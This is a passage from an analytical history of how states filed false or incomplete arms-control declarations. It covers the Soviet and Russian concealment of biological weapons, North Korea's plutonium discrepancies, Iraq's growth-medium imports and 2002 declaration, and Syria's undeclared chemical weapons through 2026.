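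The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected five days later. He wrote that there had been no accident at the military base, and that an exchange would contradict the Soviet Union's claims never to have had biological weapons. In the second argument, he used earlier false statements as a reason to keep making them. Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, backed down the next day and blamed "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Katayev and another Central Committee official still complained that Karpov had no right to disclose such information, although he had sent it only to other Soviet officials.

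After the May protest, Biopreparat and the commission that supervised the arms industry wrote a reply. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, took it to the foreign ministry. He later recalled Karpov saying he knew that "none of what is written here is true". Alibek had defected to the United States by the time he gave this account, but Karpov had been on the losing side of the January argument and had good reason to think the reply was false.

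Baker gave Shevardnadze another paper in July. On 27 and 30 July, officials met in Zaikov's office to write the reply that Shevardnadze would give Baker in Siberia on 1 August. A draft, *Comrade Shevardnadze's response to J. Baker's memo* (1990), and the final talking points, *Biological weapons*, survive. Both include the sentence "We have no biological weapons" and an assurance that nothing then going on in the Soviet Union breached the treaty.

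When the officials revised the draft, they added that the leadership had taken "special decisions" and had ordered the authorities to comply rigorously. They also added an offer of joint research on defence against biological weapons. The draft had offered visits to any facility on the American list "that had raised suspicions of breaching the Convention". The final version kept the offer but did not mention suspicions. Both versions invited American scientists to work at the listed sites.

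The officials knew that the assurance about current activities was false. Two years later, the Russian government admitted that banned work had continued until March 1992. The sentence about weapons is harder to judge, because the Soviet military removed its machines for filling bomblets and destroyed its stockpile between 1989 and 1991. Few weapons may have been left by August 1990, in which case the sentence was nearly true.

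Shevardnadze told Baker in May that he didn't think the accusation could be right but would check. In his memoirs he wrote that Baker might have doubted his honesty over "an unpleasant story I do not intend to tell here", and added that lying is always unproductive.

### What Gorbachev knew

Officials close to Gorbachev had openly discussed the programme as a weapons programme. On 27 July 1989 Yuri Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat, gave a Politburo commission a cost comparison, which Katayev wrote down. *The Dead Hand*, a set of lecture slides (Hoffman, 2011), reproduces the figures: $2,000 for conventional weapons, $800 for nuclear, $60 for chemical and $1 for biological.

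It isn't clear whether Gorbachev heard about this meeting. He led the Politburo when it discussed destroying the stockpile in November 1986, so he probably knew something by then. The firmest evidence of what he was told is a letter from Zaikov dated 15 May 1990, which Gorbachev had asked for. Zaikov wrote that by 1985 the military had 12 "recipes" for biological weapons and the means to use them, but he gave a selective history of the programme and claimed that the United States was doing the same. Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials were lying to their own president as well as to the world.

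Three weeks later, on 8 June, Margaret Thatcher told Gorbachev in Moscow that she had information about Soviet work on biological weapons. He replied that there were apparently facilities in this field, "but not quite in this direction". The British government kept its record of the conversation secret until December 2016, according to the catalogue entry in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Soviet Union* (2016). In March 1991 Baker told Gorbachev that the programme was colossal, and Gorbachev asked whether it might all be fantasy.

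Hoffman lists several possible explanations for this behaviour. Gorbachev may not have known the details, or may have believed that the Americans had a programme too. He may have thought the biological weapons establishment too strong to confront, or cared more about nuclear weapons. Or the military may have promised to close the programme and not done it. Some evidence supports this last explanation, because the Politburo had set a deadline for getting rid of the stockpile and the filling lines, and the military and Biopreparat repeatedly got it extended.

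These explanations help show why the work continued, but Gorbachev's answers were still dishonest. After Zaikov's letter, he knew enough that he could not honestly call the accusation a fantasy. Urban found British diplomats too polite to say that Gorbachev had lied, but some officials at the Russian foreign ministry did say so.

### The visits of 1991

Soviet officials offered visits in August 1990, and the first took place in January 1991. The two sides spent the intervening months negotiating over the length of each visit, the size of the team, vaccinations, note-taking and what counted as part of a site. Kelly writes that the delay gave the Soviet authorities time to clean up and prepare cover stories. Gorbachev's invitation had come without conditions, but by late 1990 his officials wanted to visit Western sites in return.

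The American and British team went to four Biopreparat institutes that Pasechnik knew well:

- At Obolensk, officials kept the visitors out of the plague laboratories and the chambers for testing germs in the air, claiming that quarantine rules required it. There were also arguments over access to a chamber for testing explosive devices.
- At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted that they were working on smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. Only two laboratories in the world had permission to keep the live virus, and Koltsovo wasn't one of them.
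- At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, staff said that the test chambers were for agricultural projects and that the milling machines were for grinding salt. They also misrepresented their work on plague.
- The fourth site was an immunology institute at Chekhov, south of Moscow.

Soviet officials couldn't remove large chambers from a building, so they claimed the chambers had innocent purposes. The visitors could recognise some of these explanations as false because Pasechnik had told them what the rooms were for. Without him, they would have found it much harder to challenge the explanation about salt, because they had limited time, trouble getting samples and no chance to study documents.

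Soviet experts visited four American sites in December 1991, days before the Soviet Union dissolved. They saw fermenters and derelict filling lines at Pine Bluff, partly dismantled test chambers at Fort Detrick and a working test range at Dugway. They concluded that the United States was keeping a weapons programme in reserve. The equipment came from the programme that President Nixon had ended in 1969, and much of it was derelict. Kelly considers the accusation an obvious attempt to match the Western one. Alibek took part in the visits in both countries. After he defected in 1992, he confirmed that the Soviet side had deceived its visitors.

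### Yeltsin's admission and Form F

Russian President Boris Yeltsin began to admit the programme in early 1992 under American pressure. In February he set up a commission to deal with it, headed by Anatoly Kuntsevich, a general from the chemical weapons programme. In April he issued a decree banning the work. The newspaper Izvestiya responded with the headline "This Means Work Was Under Way And We Were Deceived", according to the CBW Events index.

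Russia then had to put the admission in a declaration. The treaty's parties had expanded the confidence-building measures in September 1991, and one of the new forms, Form F, covered past programmes. On it, a state declares whether it has had an offensive or defensive biological programme since 1 January 1946 and, if so, gives the dates and a summary. For an offensive programme, the summary should indicate whether the work included production, testing, weaponisation, stockpiling or destruction. States are not asked for quantities or a list of everyone who took part.

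The foreign ministry submitted the Russian declaration to the United Nations a few months after Yeltsin's decree. According to Urban, it confirmed that offensive research had gone on in several places, including Leningrad, Obolensk and Koltsovo. The Soviet declaration of 1987, by contrast, had listed no Biopreparat sites. The Russian declaration also stated that all offensive work had stopped on the day of the decree.

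Officials gave a slightly different account in September 1992. Grigory Berdennikov, a deputy foreign minister, said activities banned by the treaty "were in progress from 1946 until March 1992", as The Independent's *Russia broke germ weapons ban* reported. He credited the president's decree with stopping them.

The Soviet programme began in 1928, but the declaration starts in 1946 because Form F covers the years from then on. No treaty banned the work until 1975, so the first three decades of the declared period were not violations. A decree issued in April 1992 can't have stopped the work in March. Officials may already have received orders, or Berdennikov may have been approximating. Either way, by giving an end date in 1992, he admitted that the violation had continued for months under Yeltsin's government.

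Washington and London found the declaration inadequate, partly because it did not reveal how large the programme had been or what its scientists had achieved. Kelly partly blames Form F itself, which he thought asked for too little to help judge a programme or confirm that it had ended. Russia had not properly answered even the questions on the form. In September it agreed to clarify its Form F, but by 2014 it still had not provided a summary of the offensive programme that met the form's requirements.

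The Russian government also used language that made the programme sound smaller. In September 1992 it said it had dismantled "experimental technological lines" for producing biological agents, a phrase that hardly describes the full-size factories the Soviet Union had kept on standby. Russia also said it had cut the staff of its military biological programmes by 50% and their research funds by 30%. It gave no totals, so outsiders could not check the cuts or tell how many people remained.

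The most serious objection was that the work might not have stopped. In August 1992 another defector from the institute in St Petersburg, formerly Leningrad, brought new information. Douglas Hurd, the British foreign secretary, and Lawrence Eagleburger, his American counterpart, wrote to the Russian foreign minister that parts of the programme were continuing covertly and without Yeltsin's knowledge. Urban, who obtained the letter, dates it to 24 August, and Kelly puts the protest two days earlier. The letter described work that would allow factories to produce a plague strain resistant to heat, cold and 16 antibiotics. Pasechnik said his colleagues had not succeeded in making antibiotic-resistant plague by the time he left in 1989, so if the letter was right, they had made progress since.

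The people who filed the declaration may not have known whether it was true. The foreign ministry had to certify the end of a biological programme that other parts of the government had hidden from it for 20 years. Berdennikov told Urban that the ministry didn't really know what was happening inside Biopreparat: "When we speak to those people they say 'no'." Only a few officials had ever held the special clearance for the programme. Zilinskas believes the programme was more secret than the nuclear one because the Soviet Union was about to make it illegal by signing the treaty.

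Some of those people did not accept even what Russia had already admitted. When Urban visited the St Petersburg institute in December 1992, its director, Yevgeny Sventitsky, told him that it had "never had any direct contact with making biological weapons". The Russian declaration had already named St Petersburg as a site of offensive research. Sventitsky could perhaps have defended his statement by distinguishing research from manufacture, but one of his scientists whispered to Urban not to believe him.

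### How the Trilateral visits worked

The United States, Britain and Russia tried to resolve these doubts through a joint statement of 14 September 1992, known as the Trilateral Statement. Russia agreed to let the other two visit any non-military biological site at any time, provided that commercial secrets were protected. Russian teams could visit sites in the other two countries on the same terms. The three governments also planned to exchange confidential accounts of their past programmes.

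The visiting side had to explain its concern in writing when it announced a visit, normally 24 hours in advance. Teams sometimes gave notice on a Friday for a Monday visit because the journeys were long. Under rules the three governments agreed in May 1993, the hosts had to give a briefing and provide staff who were free to discuss past work. They could also limit recording and sampling, and control what visitors saw in order to protect secrets, a practice known as managed access.

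| Date | Visitors | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| November 1992 | American and British observers | St Petersburg institute |
| October 1993 | American and British team | Pokrov and Berdsk |
| January 1994 | American and British team | Omutninsk and Obolensk |
| February 1994 | Russian team | Two Pfizer sites, at Vigo (Indiana) and Groton (Connecticut), and Plum Island (New York) |
| March 1994 | Russian team | Evans Medical, Liverpool |

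Yeltsin ordered a Russian commission of senior academics to investigate Pasechnik's former institute, and he invited American and British observers. According to Kelly, the observers asked the questions while the investigators watched. The commission concluded that the institute was doing nothing improper at the time. The observers thought that the inquiry was superficial and that some of the continuing work was worrying.

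In 1993 and 1994 the visitors had trouble telling where a site ended. The plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organisations that also interested the visitors. The Russians defined each site by its legal owner, so visitors could inspect aneighbouring building only by using one of the four visits to which they were entitled. A state can therefore declare a site accurately and still hide a good deal in adjacent buildings that have a different legal owner.

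At Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk, the visiting teams saw large production lines in hardened buildings, aerosol test chambers, space for lines to fill weapons, and much stronger containment than the current work needed. None of this was a finished weapon, and Kelly concedes that the visits produced no "smoking gun". But the evidence was fairly strong, because a civilian factory has little use for a building designed to survive an attack. The teams' reports remain secret, so outsiders have to rely largely on accounts like Kelly's.

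The Russian visits caused different problems. At Vigo, the Russians saw a ruined wartime plant for growing anthrax and filling bombs. Pfizer, which owned this site and the one at Groton, was so worried about its commercial secrets that it let the Russians in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. At Liverpool, the Russians suspected Evans Medical of making anthrax. The company had in fact packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops in the Gulf War, and it satisfied the visitors with help from government advisers.

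### Why the visits had ended by 1996

American and British officials wanted to see the military institutes next, since they considered Biopreparat only a peripheral part of the programme. The Russian side insisted on first agreeing detailed "Rules of the Road", which covered how to choose and define sites and how long visitors could stay. Discussion of these rules took up the meetings of 1994, and no Western team ever inspected a military site under the agreement.

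The exchange of confidential histories didn't go well either. At a meeting in London in April 1994 the Americans and British described their former weapons programmes, but the Russians offered nothing in return. The Russians gave their presentation in Moscow that October, and Kelly writes that it fell well short of what the other two expected.

Reciprocity made the problem worse. The Americans and British wanted to investigate a specific violation, but the agreement gave Russia similar rights, so its officials could answer each request with one of their own. The Russians asked for access to American military medical laboratories in other countries. The Western governments had questions about former Soviet sites outside Russia, which Moscow no longer controlled. Kelly thinks tougher negotiation might have avoided some of this. He also admits that reciprocity kept the process going and that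 Soviet facility directors might never have accepted foreign visitors without it.

Diplomats from the three sides last met in October 1995. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to the American secretary of state, Warren Christopher, but received no answer. Russia was mainly responsible for the failure, because it refused to open its military sites or account for its past, but by the end the Americans had also stopped trying. They had other business with Russia that seemed more likely to succeed.

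The visits confirmed what Pasechnik had said about the places inspected, and Kelly believes they encouraged Yeltsin to make his admission. Staff at Obolensk dismantled some equipment, and Berdsk and Omutninsk changed some of their work, though a shortage of money may have contributed as much as arms control. Many of the directors who had run illegal projects kept their jobs.

### What the United States left out

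The United States also appears to have filed incomplete declarations. On 4 September 2001 The New York Times revealed several secret American biodefence projects. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs, and the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment that anyone could buy. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce an anthrax strain that Russian scientists had modified to resist a vaccine. Diplomats told Jenni Rissanen, who wrote a chapter in the same VERTIC yearbook as Kelly, that the United States had not reported this work in its annual declarations. The American declarations were not public then, so readers could not check the diplomats' claim.

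The American government defended the projects as legal because their purpose was defensive. Designing a defence against a weapon is difficult without knowing how the weapon behaves. The bomblet was the hardest project to justify, because the treaty's ban on weapons and delivery equipment has no exception for protective purposes. American officials could answer that this ban covers only equipment designed for hostile use, and that they had built the copy for testing.

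Even if every project was legal, the United States should have reported them, because the forms agreed in 1991 ask states to describe their biological defence programmes. The omission would count as a false report if officials who knew about the projects also knew that the declaration left them out. This may be hard to establish, since intelligence agencies ran some of the projects and the officials filling in the forms may not have had access to them. The Soviet government had similarly withheld information from its diplomats. The American projects were far smaller than the Soviet programme, and nobody has shown that they were meant to produce weapons. But the declarations gave other states no way to tell a secret defensive project from an offensive one, even though the exchange was meant to reassure them about this.

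From 1995 to 2001 the treaty's parties negotiated a protocol that would have required declarations of biological defence sites and allowed visits to them. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, six weeks before the newspaper report, and the negotiations collapsed. Kelly attributes the collapse partly to American drug companies' anger over the Russian visits to Pfizer, which were part of a programme of visits intended to expose Soviet cheating.

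### Declarations and accusations since 2001

Participation in the annual declarations has improved slowly, and by 2023 just over half of the treaty's parties were filing them. The United States has published its declarations since about 2010, but many other governments share theirs only with fellow parties.

The American government has never accepted that Russia's declarations are complete. In April 2002 it refused to certify that Russia was complying with its commitments on chemical and biological weapons. For years the State Department complained that the annual declarations did not show whether Russia had destroyed the old programme's weapons and equipment or converted them to peaceful uses. In 2021 it went further and concluded that Russia currently has an offensive biological weapons programme, and it repeated this finding in later reports. It has published little of the evidence, so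 other governments have to decide how far to trust American intelligence. Kelly wrote in 2002 that even Western experts who had studied the visits disagreed about whether the programme was active, dormant or beyond revival.

Russian officials have occasionally encouraged such suspicions. In early 2012 Vladimir Putin gave the defence ministry a list of tasks that included developing weapons based on "genetic" principles. Such weapons would violate the treaty, but one word on a list that also mentions "psychophysical" weapons is weak evidence of a programme.

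Russia denies the American charge and accuses the United States of the same thing. In October 2018 Igor Kirillov, the general in charge of Russia's biological protection troops, cited documents from a former Georgian security minister. He said there was "a high degree of probability" that the United States was expanding its military biological capability under cover of peaceful research, according to Interfax (2018). After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia claimed that laboratories there were working on biological weapons with American help.

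Russia took its claim of a biological weapons programme in Ukraine through both of the treaty's complaint procedures. Arms Control Law's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* describes how Russia first called a consultative meeting under Article V, at which an overwhelming majority of the participating states found no merit in its case. In October Russia complained to the Security Council under Article VI and asked for an investigation by a commission of all the Council's members. The United Nations disarmament office said repeatedly that it had no evidence of such a programme. Only Russia and China voted for the investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained.

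These weak procedures had once protected the Soviet Union, and now they helped Russia as the accuser. No standing body of inspectors existed to visit the Ukrainian laboratories and publish its findings, so Russian officials could go on repeating the charge after the vote.

In December 2022 the treaty's parties set up a working group on strengthening the treaty, including its verification, a subject they had not formally taken up since 2001. The group failed to agree on its chairman's proposals in December 2024. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty, using an AI verification system. The working group decides by consensus, so Russia and the United States can each block any system that would test their own declarations.

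## Declarations tested against physical evidence: Iraq, North Korea, Syria and banned gases, 1991 to the present

Parties to the BWC had no right to visit the sites in each other's declarations, but the IAEA could take samples at the sites that North Korea declared. North Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985 and accepted inspections in April 1992. On 4 May 1992 it gave the agency its first report on its nuclear material, which listed about 90 grams of plutonium, far less than the several kilograms needed for a bomb. It said its scientists had separated this plutonium in a single campaign in March 1990, from damaged fuel rods from a small reactor at Yongbyon.

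### How the plutonium contradicted the report

Inspectors visited North Korea six times between May 1992 and February 1993. They sampled the declared plutonium and the liquid waste from reprocessing, the chemical process that separates plutonium from used fuel. They also wiped surfaces inside the sealed boxes where staff had handled plutonium. Laboratories could then check where the plutonium came from and when the North Koreans had separated it.

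To check where the plutonium came from, inspectors compared isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different masses. Uranium in a reactor absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239. The longer the fuel stays in the reactor, the more of this plutonium absorbs further neutrons and becomes plutonium-240 and then plutonium-241, so the share of heavier isotopes grows. Reprocessing doesn't change these shares, and it always leaves a little plutonium in the waste. If separated plutonium and waste came from the same batch of fuel, the plutonium in both should therefore have the same isotope shares.

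North Korea's plutonium and waste samples didn't match. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, compared them to mismatched gloves. If the waste came from other plutonium, North Korea had plutonium it hadn't declared, and the declared plutonium must have left waste somewhere else.

The laboratories dated the separation by measuring how much plutonium-241, which has a half-life of about 14 years, had decayed into americium-241. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows how long ago the reprocessing took place. The table gives the amounts that the half-life predicts for a sample measured in June 1992.

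| Plutonium separated in | Share of plutonium-241 that has decayed | Americium-241 atoms per 100 remaining plutonium-241 atoms |
|---|---|---|
| March 1989 | 15% | 17 |
| March 1990 | 10% | 12 |
| March 1991 | 6% | 6 |

The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991, whereas a single reprocessing campaign should have produced only one date. North Korea suggested innocent explanations, including contamination from a small laboratory experiment in the 1970s, but the IAEA did not think these accounted for the results.

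Inspectors could not tell from the samples how much plutonium was missing. A few drops of waste reveal the mix of isotopes, but estimating how much plutonium the North Koreans extracted also requires knowing the total volume of waste. The agency said the undeclared amount could be grams or kilograms. American intelligence agencies feared it was kilograms because the reactor had shut down for about 70 days in 1989, long enough for operators to replace much of the fuel. The old fuel could have held enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

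### What happened when North Korea refused special inspections

The waste could have settled the question, and American satellite photographs suggested where some of it was. They showed workers burying the lower floor of a building near the reprocessing plant and covering an older suspected waste site with earth and trees. North Korea said these were military sites unrelated to its nuclear programme.

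In February 1993 Blix asked for special inspections, which let the agency visit places a state has not declared. The agency had never before insisted on one that a government opposed. North Korea refused, arguing in part that the agency was relying on intelligence from an enemy. This was true of the photographs, but the agency's own inspectors had collected the samples that exposed the discrepancy.

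On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA's board reported the country to the Security Council, which in May passed a resolution asking it to reconsider and to comply with its safeguards agreement. China and Pakistan abstained. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect, but still didn't let inspectors into the two sites.

North Korea then destroyed the other main source of evidence. In May and June 1994 operators removed about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor without letting inspectors select and measure rods from known positions. Those measurements could have shown whether the fuel was the original load from the reactor's start-up in 1986 or a replacement loaded in 1989. The agency said it could no longer reconstruct the reactor's history.

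The United States considered bombing Yongbyon but instead signed the Agreed Framework with North Korea in October 1994. North Korea froze the reactor and the reprocessing plant under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and the promise of two modern reactors. It didn't have to account for its past plutonium until builders had completed a significant part of the new reactors, and they never got that far. The deal probably prevented North Korea from making much more plutonium for eight years, which mattered more than the missing material. But it also rewarded North Korea for giving up a programme after inspectors had caught it filing a false report.

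The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, another way to make material for a bomb. North Korea left the NPT in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. In 2008, during later negotiations, it gave American officials about 18,000 pages of operating records to support a new plutonium declaration. The Washington Post reported that American scientists had found traces of highly enriched uranium on the paper. North Korea still denied having an enrichment programme, but in 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a plant with about 2,000 centrifuges.

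### Iraq's growth medium

After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered it in April 1991 to declare all its chemical and biological weapons. Iraq said it had no biological weapons. That August it admitted to some military research, which it described as defensive.

The Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to disarm Iraq. Its inspectors could go anywhere in the country and demand documents and interviews. These powers came from the Council's resolution, not from the BWC, which Iraq had signed in 1972. Few governments would accept such inspections unless they had lost a war, as Iraq had. *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022) says that Iraq's programme underlined the BWC's lack of verification.

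Even with these powers, UNSCOM spent nearly four years looking for proof of a biological weapons programme. Its best evidence came from records that inspectors obtained in early 1995 from European suppliers of bacterial growth medium, a mixture of nutrients for growing bacteria. Hospitals use it to identify infections, but producing anthrax bacteria in quantity also requires it.

The records showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the medium in 1988. By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the imports would have lasted them at least 195 years, but the medium keeps for only a few. The packaging was also unsuited to hospitals, which usually buy small containers because the medium spoils after opening. Iraq had ordered drums of 25 to 100 kilograms.

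Inspectors found about 22 tonnes of the medium and could not account for the other 17. Iraqi officials said that the health ministry had ordered too much by mistake and had sent the missing medium to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed it after the war. They produced forged documents to support this account. UNSCOM told the Security Council in April 1995 that Iraq had probably used the medium to make biological weapons agents.

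On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made large amounts of anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin, mainly at Al Hakam, a plant it had previously said made animal feed. But it denied putting either agent into weapons, and said it had destroyed all of both before the 1991 Gulf War.

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons industry, defected to Jordan in early August. The government evidently expected him to reveal what he knew. Within days it withdrew its July account and told UNSCOM that it had made more biological agents than it had admitted and had filled more than 150 bombs and 25 missile warheads with them. It blamed Kamel for the earlier concealment and took inspectors to his chicken farm, where they found more than half a million pages of weapons documents.

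Smithson argues that UNSCOM forced Iraq to admit both making and weaponising biological agents, and that this disproves the common belief that biological inspections can't work. The evidence is good on production, which Iraq admitted before Kamel defected, but weaker on weaponisation, because Iraq denied filling any weapons until he did. The inspections still helped indirectly, because inspectors already knew enough to test what he and the government said next, and could question scientists and dig up the remains of bombs.

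### A true denial that few believed

In November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq 30 days to submit an "accurate, full, and complete" declaration of its weapons programmes. Iraq handed over about 12,000 pages on 7 December and said it had no banned weapons. The American government rejected the declaration within two weeks and called its omissions a breach of the resolution. American and British troops invaded in March 2003.

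The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led investigation, reported in 2004 that there were no stockpiles. Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and destroyed the declared ones under UNSCOM's supervision by 1994. It had closed its biological programme by 1996. The New York Times later reported that American troops had found about 5,000 chemical munitions between 2004 and 2011, which dated from before 1991 and many of which were corroded or empty. Iraq's declaration was therefore incomplete, but its central claim was right.

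Iraq's claim that its undeclared weapons no longer existed was hard to check because it had destroyed them without inspectors present and kept few records. It couldn't invite inspectors to watch because it was still hiding some of the programmes at the time. When it had to prove years later that the weapons were gone, it often had little evidence beyond the testimony of witnesses who had lied before.

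Anthrax was one of the hardest cases. Blix, who by then headed UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, told the Security Council in January 2003 that Iraq had not convincingly shown that it destroyed its anthrax. He also said that the new declaration left out about 650 kilograms of growth medium whose import Iraq had acknowledged in a 1999 submission. That amount could produce about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax.

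After the invasion, Iraqi scientists told American investigators that they had dumped some of the anthrax near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces in 1991. They had kept quiet because they feared what he would do to them. Iraq may therefore have given inspectors an incomplete account of anthrax that no longer existed, partly because its scientists had deceived Hussein.

Saddam Hussein also had a reason to leave some doubt about Iraq's weapons. He told his American interrogator in 2004 that he had worried more about looking weak to Iran than about an American attack. Prisoners have reasons to improve their stories, but his explanation fits his reluctance to cooperate fully until very late.

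Iraq's history of lying made suspicion reasonable. In a 2006 review of its own mistakes, the CIA concluded that the revelations of 1995 had taught its analysts to treat each new Iraqi disclosure as evidence of further deception. Iraqi leaders had seen some of their later disclosures as real attempts to end the matter. Inspectors had also left Iraq in December 1998, ahead of American and British air strikes, and couldn't return for four years, during which Iraq could have restarted its weapons programs.

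But Iraq's past lying doesn't explain why American officials were so certain. A denial from a state that often lies is almost no evidence either way, so treating it as proof of guilt would be a mistake. American intelligence agencies had already concluded in October 2002, two months before Iraq filed the declaration, that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons."

Several reasons for that conclusion had little to do with Iraq's record. An Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball, invented a story about mobile germ laboratories, and American analysts relied on it although none of them had questioned him before the war. The CIA insisted that some aluminium tubes were for uranium centrifuges, but specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were for rockets. A presidential commission found in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war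 judgments about Iraq's weapons.

Officials often cited Kamel's defection as proof that Iraq hid weapons from inspectors, but he had also told UNSCOM in August 1995 that Iraq had destroyed all its chemical and biological weapons on his orders. Newsweek published this part of his testimony only weeks before the invasion.

New physical evidence also had too little influence. UNMOVIC carried out more than 700 inspections between November 2002 and March 2003 and found no stockpiles. In February, Blix warned the Council not to "jump to the conclusion" that the unaccounted-for chemical agent existed. He later recalled that inspectors found something at only three of the sites suggested by intelligence agencies, and no weapons of mass destruction at any of them.

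A rough calculation shows how much these results should have reduced confidence that Iraq had stockpiles. Suppose an analyst was 90% sure in November 2002 that the stockpiles existed, and thought that, if they did, inspectors had an even chance of finding some within four months. After four months without a find, the analyst should have been about 82% sure, or 64% if the inspectors' chance of success was 80%. Both figures would have justified continuing the inspections, but not the certainty that American and British leaders expressed.

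Iraq's past lies probably account for most of the initial suspicion, including among governments that opposed the war. Poor intelligence work turned that suspicion into false certainty. The decision to invade before inspectors had finished was political, and better declarations from Iraq might not have changed it.

### What Syria left out in 2013

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) in September 2013, three weeks after rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. The United States had threatened to bomb Syria over the attack. The CWC bans chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects what its members declare. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. According to the Associated Press (2026), it claimed to have chemical weapons at 26 locations.

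Much of Syria's declaration was true. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 facilities and of all the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014. But inspectors began finding gaps in the declaration almost immediately. In 2015 Reuters reported that they had found traces of sarin and another nerve agent, VX, at a military research site where Syria had declared none. Syria also said it had already converted about 2,000 chemical bombs to conventional use, but it couldn't document this.

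When inspectors confronted Syrian officials with a discrepancy, they usually amended the declaration or offered a new explanation. By 2021 Syria had amended its declaration at least 17 times, in some cases adding laboratories, production sites or chemicals it had left out. An honest government may also need to correct its declaration, especially during a civil war, but Syria, like Iraq before it, tended to admit things only after inspectors had found evidence of them.

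The sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 provided stronger evidence. Inspectors had kept samples of a sarin ingredient from the stockpile that Syria gave up in 2014, and sarin from the attack contained unusual impurities that matched those samples. A joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW concluded that the Syrian government was responsible. Syria and Russia rejected this conclusion. If the match was right, Syria had not accounted for all the material from its programme.

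In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons and the sites connected to three attacks in March 2017. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the CWC's members suspended some of its rights, including its vote. The United Nations' *Letter dated 26 June 2024 from the Secretary-General* (2024) forwarded the OPCW's 129th monthly report on the programme to the Security Council. By then inspectors had known for a decade that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but they couldn't search the country for what was missing.

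### What inspectors have found in Syria since 2024

President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities invited the inspectors in. The OPCW's monthly report of 24 May 2026, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme*, says that more than 100 locations beyond the 26 Syria had declared may have had a role in the programme.

By the time of the report, inspectors had visited more than 20 locations and considered that at least four could be declarable under the CWC. They still had work to do on these sites, and some of the others may be irrelevant, so the figure of 100 is not a count of weapons sites that Syria hid.

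The physical evidence came in several forms:

- Buried barrels: samples from August 2025 contained a chemical warfare agent and a product of its decay. Samples from January 2026 contained another agent as well.
- Documents: in January and March 2026 the authorities handed over 37 boxes of papers. The last three boxes alone held more than 7,500 pages.
- Munitions: in May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites in northern coastal and central Syria, along with chemicals and equipment that they were still analysing.

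Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), a United Nations news report. Britain's delegate told the Security Council the discoveries were further proof that Assad had tried to deceive other countries. Russia's delegate complained that the OPCW was assigning blame too quickly and had "long ago compromised itself".

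The new government has an interest in discrediting the old one, so outsiders shouldn't rely on its word alone. But inspectors can examine the bombs and analyse the chemicals for themselves. Wartime confusion could explain a few misplaced munitions, but it is a poor explanation for dozens of them at several undeclared sites, together with the earlier sarin evidence and the decade of evasive answers. Investigators may learn from the documents which officials approved the false declaration.

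Inspectors can lose evidence even when a government cooperates. In January 2026 they visited the Aleppo area, where 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a location that Syria had reported to the OPCW. The Syrian army opened an investigation. Two months later, threats in the region forced the inspectors to leave the country for several weeks.

The May report still listed 19 of the 26 problems that inspectors had raised since 2014 as unresolved, and said they involved potentially large quantities of undeclared weapons and agents. It also said that Syria's declaration could not yet "be considered as accurate and complete". Syria remains obliged to correct the declaration despite its change of government. The OPCW (2026) had announced in March that it was reassessing the whole programme, with a complete inventory of sites, munitions and equipment.

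Destruction of the newly found weapons began in the summer. On 24 November, OPCW director-general Sabrina Dallafior said that inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 undeclared bombs in August (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). In September, Syria's envoy, Ibrahim Olabi, had called this work the first destruction since the change of government (Hürriyet Daily News, *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapon materials*).

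Syria had given the OPCW about 100,000 documents by October, according to the state news agency article *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program* (Jeles, 2026). In November, a Syrian minister announced the destruction of a first chemical missile under OPCW verification, the same agency reported in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026).

### CFC-11 in the air

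Scientists can use air samples to test a country's declaration without entering the country. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls gases that damage the ozone layer, and its members report each year how much they produce. One of these gases, CFC-11, was once used to make insulating foam. The protocol banned almost all production of it worldwide from 2010, and countries had reported almost none since 2006.

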